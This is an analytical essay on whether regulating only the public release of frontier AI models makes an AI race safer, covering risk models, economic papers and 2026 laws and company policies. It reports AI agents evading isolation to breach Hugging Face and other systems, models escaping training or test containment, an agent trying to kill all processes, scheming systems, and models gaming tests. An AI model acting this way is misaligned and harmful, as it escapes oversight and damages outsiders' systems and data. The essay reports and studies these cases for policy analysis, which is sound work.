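# Regulating the Most Dangerous Deployment Step in an AI Race: Theory and Evidence

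## The stages of an AI race and what a rule on one stage means

An AI race is a competition in which a developer gains by reaching a capability or a market before its rivals. The developers are mostly companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that build general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, interpret images and operate software. A developer trains a new model, begins to use it in-house, often gives a few outside partners access, and then releases it to the public or to all customers. Many proposals for regulation concern only this last stage, full deployment.

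Suppose a government regulates only full deployment. A company may train any model and use it internally however it likes, but may not offer it to the public until it has shown that the model is acceptably safe. This rule very likely makes the release safer. Whether it makes the whole race safer depends on what the company does with the model while it waits, what its rivals do meanwhile, and how much of the danger lay in the release to begin with. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, wants safeguards to cover risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases.

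### From training to full deployment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the making of an AI system into six steps, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. The steps overlap, and developers go back and forth between them. Four stages matter for regulation: training, internal deployment, limited release and full deployment.

Training produces the capability. Developers run billions or trillions of examples through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, then refine the result with narrower data and rewards for good outputs. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, and at this stage it has earned nothing. A developer in a hurry can skimp on security or on filtering dangerous knowledge out of the data. Poor security is a risk because training ends in a file of weights,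 the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who steals a copy of the file has the model. For this reason, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), a post by a group that evaluates frontier models, treats even storing a powerful model's weights as a possible threat.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model before or without releasing it. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), it is attractive because AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour. A model that does part of their work speeds up development of the next model, which does more of it, so the leading company pulls further ahead. The shortcut at this stage is to run the model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than any customer would get. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes two ways this could end badly.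 In one, the company unknowingly uses a scheming system (one that covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend) for AI research, where it can gather resources undetected. In the other, the system works as intended and the company accumulates power that no outsider can see or check. Both were hypothetical in April 2025, when the paper was published, and it acknowledges how little outsiders know about internal use.

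The law also blurs the line between training and internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points to exemptions for "research" that could cover a system already doing a company's daily work. It also observes that internal use comes before release, and that what a company does with its best model now determines which products exist later, and when.

Limited release gives selected outsiders access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted access among the available strategies. The developer gains early revenue and evidence from real use while keeping some control over who uses the model. The developer can cut corners by admitting partners with poor security, or by treating an uneventful trial among experts as proof of how the model will perform with millions of public users. Limited release can last a long time. *Beware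 delaying public deployment*, an opinion essay from mid-2026, notes that Anthropic began using its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February and had still not released it to the public four months later.

Full deployment gives a developer access to the market. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) give several reasons why releasing first is an advantage, including that users generate data that improve the model and that customers who have built their work around one system find it costly to switch. A developer can release sooner by testing less. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and METR received access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release. Dropping outside tests of that length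 would therefore save about a month. After release, harm can come from a malfunction or from any member of the public who misuses the model. A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it, as Choi and colleagues assume in their analysis, but Bengio and colleagues stress that no one can recall open-weight models, which users download, and that their safeguards are easier to remove.

### The forms a deployment rule can take

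A deployment rule is a ban, licence, safety standard, penalty or liability that applies when a developer releases a model.

A ban above a threshold forbids the release of any model whose danger exceeds a stated level, so the developer must make the model safer or forgo the sale. Anthropic has drafted one such ban. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the US government could block a model's release or use only if a disaster were foreseeable and imminent, and would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge.

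A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must produce evidence and wait for an authority's approval before releasing anything. Compulsory evaluation may not have the same effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, must evaluate models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The institute concludes that how effective the requirement was would depend on CAISI's staff and tools.

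A minimum safety standard sets tests or protections that every release must meet. It raises the cost of releasing and prevents developers from competing by offering less safety than the standard requires, provided that the tests measure the right thing. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so tests could miss a dangerous capability.

Fines and liability leave the release decision to the developer but can make releasing more expensive. A developer can be fined for breaking a rule even if no harm follows, so it weighs the size of the fine and the chance of being caught against the gain from releasing early. Liability applies only when harm occurs, so the developer considers the damages it expects to pay. These exclude any disaster so large that the developer would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims.

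Lawmakers could apply most of these instruments at an earlier stage. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially 10 days and perhaps eventually 90. annawang would still allow further training, arguing that developers would otherwise submit fewer versions for testing. The first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further and would temporarily halt all improvement of frontier capabilities, including those of internal models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the EU AI Act, which is already law, may cover models they never make public.

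### Three meanings of "safer"

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, consider a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms, and they count the way people deploy and use it as part of the matter. That is a definition for one system. Someone who claims that a rule makes an AI race safer may mean any of three things:

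- lower risk per release, i.e. a smaller probability that a given release ends in disaster;
- lower total risk, i.e. a smaller probability of disaster over the whole race, from every stage and every developer together;
- higher social welfare, i.e. a better balance once the benefits that the rule delays or prevents also count.

Risk per release can fall while total risk rises. Take a single developer, with numbers invented for the purpose. Each month of internal use carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, and an unregulated release carries a 10 percent chance. If the model spends *n* months in-house and the release has risk *r*, then

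total risk = 1 − 0.99ⁿ × (1 − *r*).

Now a licensing rule cuts the risk of the release to 4 percent.

| Case | Months of internal use | Risk per release | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3 | 10% | 12.7% |
| Rule, same timetable | 3 | 4% | 6.9% |
| Rule, longer internal use | 12 | 4% | 14.9% |

If the developer keeps to its timetable, the rule nearly halves total risk. If it spends nine more months using the model on its own research while it prepares its application, total risk is higher than with no rule, even though the release itself is less than half as dangerous. The rule stops reducing total risk once internal use reaches about 9.4 months in total. These results assume that internal use carries a 1 percent risk per month. At 0.1 percent, the rule lowers total risk from 10.3 to 5.1 percent even with the nine extra months. The example therefore can't establish whether a release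 rule backfires, but it shows that the answer depends on how dangerous internal use is compared with release and how much longer the rule makes internal use last.

A limit on risk per month can be similarly uninformative about total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a government that caps the monthly probability of catastrophe and sets a deadline for development. With a monthly ceiling *c* over *T* months, the total probability can be as high as 1 − e^(−*cT*), or 77.2 percent in the paper's scenario. The simulated risk under one of the policies is far lower, at 2 percent if safety research is as productive as the paper's fitted value and 8 percent at the bound of the productivity range. These lower figures depend on assumptions about safety research, and the ceiling by itself guarantees little. The paper also notes that the policy with the lowest risk need not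 be the one under which customers lose the least service, so minimizing total risk may not maximize social welfare.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race for a large prize in which enforcing caution can prevent disasters and still lower welfare. A careful developer moves at speed 1, while a careless one moves at speed *s* but loses everything with probability *p*. Two careless developers finish *s* times as fast as two careful ones and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*. When the prize is close, developers therefore do better if all are careful only when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. For *s* = 1.5, that means a risk above one third. Between one third and 0.78, developers left to themselves tend to be careless although all would do better with caution, so enforcement raises welfare. Above 0.78, they are careful without enforcement.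 Below one third, enforcement would still prevent the disasters but would lower welfare, because in the model the lost speed is worth more than the avoided losses.

That last result measures welfare as the racers' average payoff and leaves out bystanders. If the model also counted harm to people with no share in the prize, the range in which carelessness looks socially desirable would presumably shrink. The thresholds are also theoretical, since Han and colleagues used a model because data on the race were lacking.

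Delaying a release may give up some safety as well as revenue. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that public access lets outside researchers study a model, lets defenders prepare against misuse, and keeps society from falling too far behind what companies have in-house. The author holds this view tentatively, and grants that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term and that public models help rival developers catch up.

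### Equilibrium, externality and displacement

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100. If both test for a month, they earn 50 each. If only one rushes, it takes 70 and leaves its rival 30, but it expects to lose 10 through accidents, so it earns 60. If both rush, each earns 40. Whatever its rival does, a developer earns more by rushing (60 against 50, or 40 against 30), so the equilibrium is for both to rush, even though both would earn more if both tested. A fine of more than 10 for rushing would make testing the better choice for each developer.

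An equilibrium may be good for no one, and a rule can replace one equilibrium with another. A fair test of a rule therefore compares the equilibrium without it to the equilibrium with it, at every stage. In the middle row of the table above, the developer faces a new rule and carries on as before. This is an equilibrium only if the developer has no reason to change its timetable.

An externality is harm that a developer's choice imposes on others and that the developer does not pay for. Choi and colleagues define it as the gap between the harm to society and the firm's liability. They also define a benefit externality, which is the value that consumers receive beyond what the firm earns. Suppose a disaster would cost society 100, of which the firm would pay 10, and a safe product would be worth 10, of which the firm would keep 1. The firm then bears a tenth of the harm and collects a tenth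 of the benefit. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist with these equal shares would choose the same release date as society would. If its liability were only 5, it would release too readily. Even when the shares are equal, competition can move firms away from society's choice, because each firm also stands to gain what its rival loses.

Displacement is the movement of risky behaviour from what a rule covers to a stage, firm, product or country it does not cover. It is hard to establish. Stix and colleagues expect companies to hold back their best models for competitive reasons, so a company that kept more of its work in-house after a release rule took effect might have done so anyway. Attributing the change to the rule would require knowing what the company would have done without it.

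A deployment rule can fall short in three ways. First, it can displace the race to other stages, with developers racing harder in training and internal use, where the rule does not apply. Second, the burden can move to another party. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a developer that invests in the performance and safety of a general model, and specialists in healthcare, law and finance that then build on it with their own investments. A rule for one of these parties may change how much safety work the others do. Competing firms and other countries may also take up what a regulated developer gives up. Third, precautions can weaken, because a developer may respond to a safety measure that makes each risky act less dangerous by taking more risk. This is known as risk compensation.

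## Where the danger arises: training, internal use or release

Even if every developer obeyed a deployment rule and changed nothing else, the rule could remove only the danger that arises at or after release. How much danger that is depends partly on the kind of harm, because some harms require public use of the model and others can occur once it is trained.

### Harms and the stages at which they begin

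Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack or a weapon normally has to wait until the developer gives outsiders access, so most misuse begins at limited release and grows with full deployment. A rule governing release therefore covers nearly all misuse. The exceptions are misuse by employees inside the company and by anyone who obtains a stolen copy.

Accidents can begin as soon as somebody gives the model work to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and the company withdrew access until it had built new tests and monitoring. In one case, recounted by IT Brief, the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop in its computing environment, but the command timed out.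 Other accidents appear only after public release. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků's essay for the Centre for Future Generations, gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users.

Loss of control means that a system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot stop it. This can happen before anyone decides to release a model, because developers now let models run code and use software tools during training and testing. Release adds many more copies, users and permissions. Nobody knows how much of the danger arises before release and how much after, and most of the disagreement about release rules is about this question.

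A model can be stolen as soon as its weights exist. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that Anthropic delayed training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. A stolen model could be misused even if its developer never released it, and a rule on release would not bind the thief.

No one can recall published weights, so release is the last chance to prevent harm from them. Users can also change what they download. Janků cites research in which a few training examples undid a model's safeguards, possibly for as little as $200, and he adds that further training or extra tools can give a model dangerous capabilities it lacked when its developer tested it. An adequate test before publication would therefore have to cover what others could turn the model into. A release rule presumably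 matters more for these models than for hosted ones, since so much of their danger depends on a single irreversible decision.

### State hazard and step hazard

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* contains a formula for danger that does not depend on the kind of harm, although the paper applies it to loss of control. It combines the danger of having a model of a given capability in use (state hazard) with the danger of creating a more capable one (step hazard), a distinction the paper credits to Nick Bostrom:

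hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of capability growth] × e^(−*S*)

- *F* is the capability of the most advanced model, on a scale from 0 (an AI that fully automates software engineering) to 1 (an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks).
- *h*(*F*) is the state hazard, i.e. the danger per month of operating a model of capability *F*.
- The speed of capability growth is the amount by which *F* rises per month.
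- *k*(*F*) is the danger per unit of capability gained. Multiplied by the speed, it gives the step hazard per month.
- *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The paper measures it by the protection it gives, so that adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard.

The hazard is the monthly rate at which disaster occurs, given that it has not already occurred. If the hazard adds up to *H* over a period, the probability of disaster in that period is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 percent.

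Slower development affects the two hazards differently. Suppose that state hazard is 0.01 a month and that a planned gain in capability carries a total step hazard of 0.10. If the gain takes 10 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.20. If it takes 20 months, the step hazard is still 0.10, but the cumulative state hazard doubles to 0.20, for a total of 0.30. Slowing down increases the danger here because the example assumes no progress in safety knowledge. If safety research instead removes 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard each month, the rate in the paper's main scenario, the totals are 0.13 for 10 months and 0.14 for 20. With these numbers, slowing down reduces danger only if research removes more than about 10 percent a month.

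### What a release delay changes

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same formula. Neither paper divides *h*(*F*) between public and internal use, but the division is necessary here because delaying a release affects the two differently. The table shows what happens to the hazard from a new model and its successors while the new model's release is delayed. Older models already on the market remain in use as before.

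| During the delay, the developer | State hazard, public use | State hazard, internal use | Step hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses the model and trains successors | none yet | continues | continues |
| stops using the model but trains successors | none yet | falls to the risk from stored weights | continues, probably at a lower monthly rate |
| stops both | none yet | falls to the risk from stored weights | none |

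The monthly rate probably falls in the second case because the developer can't use its best model for research. In Gan's scenario, research goes ten times as fast with a model at the top of the capability scale as with one at the bottom, given the same computing power. The step hazard of reaching any given capability stays the same, apart from the effect of what the developer learns about safety in the extra time.

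In all three cases the hazard from public use is "none yet", because public use begins only when the delay ends. A delay therefore lowers that hazard only through safety knowledge, the last factor in the formula. At the scenario's rate of 8.3 percent a month, a six-month delay makes public use about 40 percent less dangerous. If the developer learns nothing during the delay, public use is just as dangerous when it begins six months later.

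What a developer learns while a release is delayed depends on how it uses its computing power. In the scenario, 45 percent of that power serves customers, 50 percent goes to capability research and 5 percent goes to safety research. A developer with nothing to sell could move the customers' whole share to capability research, which would then go about 38 percent faster, or to safety research, which would make safety knowledge grow about twice as fast. A real company would keep selling its older models, so both effects would be smaller. But a delay can still speed up either kind of research, and a rule that covers only release leaves that choice to the developer.

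The risk of a pause also depends on how dangerous the model already is. In the scenario, an early 12-month pause in development adds just 0.018 to cumulative hazard, because the first model is fairly harmless, and the year of safety research cuts all later hazard by 64 percent. The probability of disaster falls from 75 to 40 percent. The paper chose its rate of safety learning to produce the 40 percent, a judgement it took from the AI Futures Project, so the fall is weaker evidence than it seems. A late pause is much riskier. Just before the end of the scale, state hazard alone is about 0.60 a month, so pausing development for one month while the model stayed in use would carry a risk of more than 40 percent. Nobody has measured any of these rates. If they are even roughly right, keeping a very capable model off the market does little good while its developer keeps using it.

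### Where published models place the danger

Economic models of the race must assume where the danger arises, and their assumptions differ widely. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) places it entirely in development. Two firms advance a technology until they stop, and the chance of disaster at each moment depends on how far the leading firm has advanced. Using the technology is harmless, so once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built. It is as if disaster would strike at some unknown level of technology and the firms had stopped before reaching it. In terms of the formula, *h*(*F*) is zero and all the hazard is step hazard. In this model, a rule that delayed release without changing development would remove none of the danger.

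In a second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), model the danger as coming from capabilities that are too far ahead of safety. They assume a safety threshold that rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm's capabilities can at full speed. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any time, and the hazard can be greater the further above it the firm is. Stopping development does not end the danger at once, because the firm's existing capability is still above the threshold. If safety advances at half of the firms' top speed, a firm that races for a year beyond the threshold must then stand still for another year before safety catches up, and the hazard continues throughout. The main version of the model does not distinguish between internal and released capability,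 so withholding a model from release would not reduce the danger there either.

In a variant in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms deploy each model after a fixed lag, and both profit and risk depend only on the models they have deployed. A firm can then have an undeployed model well above the safety threshold at no risk, provided that safety catches up before the lag ends. Choi and colleagues' analysis of release dates likewise treats release as the decision that exposes society to harm. Under these assumptions, a release rule could in principle remove all the danger.

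Gan's two papers lie in between, with state hazard and step hazard each making up half of the total on the full-speed path. This split limits how much a release rule could achieve. A 75 percent probability of disaster corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. If all state hazard came from public use and a perfect rule eliminated it without changing anything else, a hazard of 0.69 would remain, or a 50 percent probability of disaster. If half of the state hazard came from internal use, the probability would be 65 percent. The 75 percent figure is at the high end of estimates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also cites one group of forecasters at 25 percent and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, though these concern longer periods or differently worded outcomes.

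Gan states that the equal split is also an assumption. Across these papers, the share of the danger that a release rule could remove ranges from none to all, and each modeller chose that share at the outset. A theoretical result that a release rule makes the race safer is therefore only as credible as its assumption about the stage at which the danger arises.

### The pre-release incidents of 2026

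Until 2026, the argument that unreleased models could harm outsiders rested mostly on hypothetical cases. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dates the start of the attack to 11 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one still awaiting release.

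Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents had gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets. Earlier problems included unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July, according to OpenAI's own technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warnings and that its agents had also entered other outside systems.

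According to the Hindustan Times' account of Anthropic's stock-market filing, four of the company's models also reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. An early version of one model gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed its settings and reached one person's private data. The newspaper calls these incidents previously undisclosed, but *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) had covered escapes at both companies earlier, on 4 August. Newsbomb's *Anthropic*, a Greek report on the filing, adds that the company found no evidence that the models had concealed their actions or worked together.

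The third case arose in training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model at OpenAI escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September. The model reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements OpenAI had made after July were not enough to prevent this.

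These cases show that models can affect outsiders during training and testing, before a rule that applies only at release takes effect. OpenAI similarly writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

The cases also suggest that testing, though usually seen as a precaution, can itself create danger. The July agents were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI was measuring what they could do and expected the test environment to contain them. A licence that required more tests of this kind before release, without setting standards for containing them, could increase the danger during testing while reducing it after release.

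These incidents don't establish how often such failures occur. Calculating a rate would require the total hours of testing, training and internal use, which no developer has published. Dividing 700 by the tens of thousands of agents launched would also be misleading, because the agents recruited one another, and those that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. Disclosure is also uneven. Hugging Face happened to detect the July intrusion, but other incidents may have gone unnoticed, and a company that reports its failures looks worse than one that doesn't. There is also no matching count for released models, so the frequency of incidents can't be compared between stages.

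The evidence is incomplete even for the best-documented case. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The earlier incidents were outside their remit, and they did not check OpenAI's own report. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to answer questions including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Without those answers, it is hard to know whether better containment would remove most of this risk or whether the same tendencies would appear in ordinary internal use. All three cases caused limited damage, so they are weak evidence about the probability of a catastrophe.

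### Whether to regulate release or development

An October 2026 opinion article in the Observer argues for regulating release. Its author wants investment and research to continue at full speed, with stronger checks before a new model becomes widely available. The proposal follows the example of the pharmaceutical industry, where laboratories work on compounds that could be dangerous and regulators check them before they reach pharmacies. The article also points to China, which already requires security assessments for some AI services, but acknowledges that Chinese regulators care more about content and social stability than about loss of control.

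The drug analogy holds for misuse and for many accidents, because these require public access to the model. It is weaker for loss of control, because an AI model can escape a laboratory or help build its successor, which an experimental drug can't do. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems, for example, were supposed to stay in a laboratory. The article itself departs somewhat from the analogy, since it supports having independent evaluators monitor models during development.

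Janků argues that governments should decide which systems are too risky to build and demand safety guarantees before development starts. He accepts that tests before release are necessary but considers them insufficient because a dangerous capability may emerge only in use, a capable model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, and a model that fails its test still exists and can leak or be stolen. He also expects systems that keep learning after release, which would gradually make earlier test results meaningless.

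Both sides can use the fact that tests miss things to support their view. Janků sees it as a reason to intervene earlier. OpenAI takes its experience with the long-running model as support for releasing in stages, since limited use revealed problems that evaluations had missed, while few people were exposed to them. The choice between these conclusions depends on how bad the first failure is likely to be, because staged use works well if early failures are small and instructive but badly if nobody can recover from the first serious one.

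One difficulty with acting before development is that the regulator has the least evidence then. Step hazard exists because nobody knows a model's properties before it is trained, so a guarantee in advance would have to rest on predictions. A rule on internal use, such as annawang's waiting period for safety tests, comes after training and can use tests of the actual model.

Rules on release are easier to enforce than earlier controls because anyone can see that a company has put a product on the market. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* sets out what a regulator would have to observe to enforce the earlier controls. A full pause in research requires knowing that no computing power is training or improving models. Making researchers use older models requires knowing which model they are using, and a cap on monthly risk requires an estimate of the hazard itself. A government that can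 observe none of this may still be able to enforce a release rule, however much of the danger comes earlier.

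## Which stages current laws and company policies cover

None of the laws described here requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The laws mostly require documents, some of which are due well before release. Company policies go further in some respects, but companies can change them.

| Instrument | Duties before release | Duties at release | Sanction | Status in December 2026 |
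|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notification and safety work from the start of training, for models bound for the EU market | Documentation, incident reports, continued risk assessment | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, regular summaries of risk from internal use | Transparency report | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
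| New York RAISE Act | Published safety protocol | Transparency report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Controls and audits during training | The same controls during deployment | None | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards during development at the Critical level | Safeguards from the High level upwards | None of its own | Company policy |
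| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy v3 | Risk reports, no firm duty to pause | Risk reports | None of its own | Company policy |

### The EU AI Act

The Act's duties for general-purpose models depend first on how much computation was used to train them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model may count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. At 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and the model may then count as posing systemic risk. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists providers' duties. Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also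 notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

It is less clear when these duties begin. EUbusiness describes them as binding on providers that place models on the EU market, from 2 August 2025 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for models already on sale before 2 August 2025. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, once a model qualifies, the duties apply from the start of pre-training, the long first phase of training, and continue through every later modification. The Commission also expects providers to contact it while they are still developing a model with systemic risk. A company that intends to sell a model in Europe therefore has duties while it is still training the model.

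Officials and some lawyers disagree about whether the Act can apply to a model that is not yet on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers reply that the Act covers only models already on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

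On the official's reading, the Act applies to a model once it escapes. The law could then penalise a developer whose containment failed, but it would not clearly require good containment for a model the developer never meant to sell. The risk of a penalty would still give developers a reason to be careful, since they can't know in advance which test will go wrong. But it would be a weaker reason than a direct duty, because the regulator would learn of poor containment only after it failed, and only if someone noticed.

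The EU AI Act's enforcement powers are new. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient. Article 93 lets it make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is the closest the Act comes to a ban on release, although this power applies after release. The Commission sent its first requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq gives the 29th. The requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market.

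According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, the maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The same report quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Her remark concerns release, although the incidents that prompted it happened in tests.

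### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from using a model internally. They must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. The statute defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for helping to develop or evaluate the model. Even if they release nothing, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

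SB 53 covers internal deployment, but only requires developers to disclose information. A developer that concluded its internal use was dangerous would have to report this to the state, but the state could not order it to stop. The statute allows penalties against a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so a voluntary promise can become enforceable once the company includes it in the framework.

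This gives a company a reason to promise less in the document the state can enforce. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi takes this as evidence that the company will, if necessary, submit one document to satisfy the law and keep another as its real policy. Having two documents doesn't prove evasion, since a legal filing and a research policy serve different readers. But readers have to consult the compliance document to learn which of Anthropic's commitments California can enforce.

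New York's RAISE Act originally came much closer to a full deployment rule. It would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version removes this prohibition. It also drops the yearly independent audit, which California's law never required. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, so the final Act does not bar any release.

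The remaining requirement at release is a transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of the content listed in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) is easy to provide, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The Act also gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

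A developer can release a dangerous model and still satisfy the release duties in both states if it describes the danger truthfully. Publicity may still deter careless releases, because customers, insurers and courts can read the report. How much it deters them is an empirical question, and the New York law has not yet taken effect.

### The White House order and accord

Federal policy in the United States is voluntary. Under an order of 2 June 2026, developers can choose to have "covered frontier models" reviewed before release, according to PPC Land. Seventeen months earlier, on his first day in office, President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers to report safety tests to the government. A developer that expects a bad result can decline the new review, so the models that most need it may not go through it.

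The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, covers more stages. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its four layers of control. First, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and deployment, and to make sure the models do not break into technical systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an external auditor or evaluator checks them independently. Fourth, a board committee receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed.

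The Accord is broader than a deployment rule but much weaker. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it appoints no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. None of the four layers requires a company to stop training or hold back a release when an audit goes badly. The Accord's text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

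### What the companies have promised

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during its development as well. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which makes the standard depend on what competitors do. This is the problem a law is supposed to solve. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach, so the wording may change.

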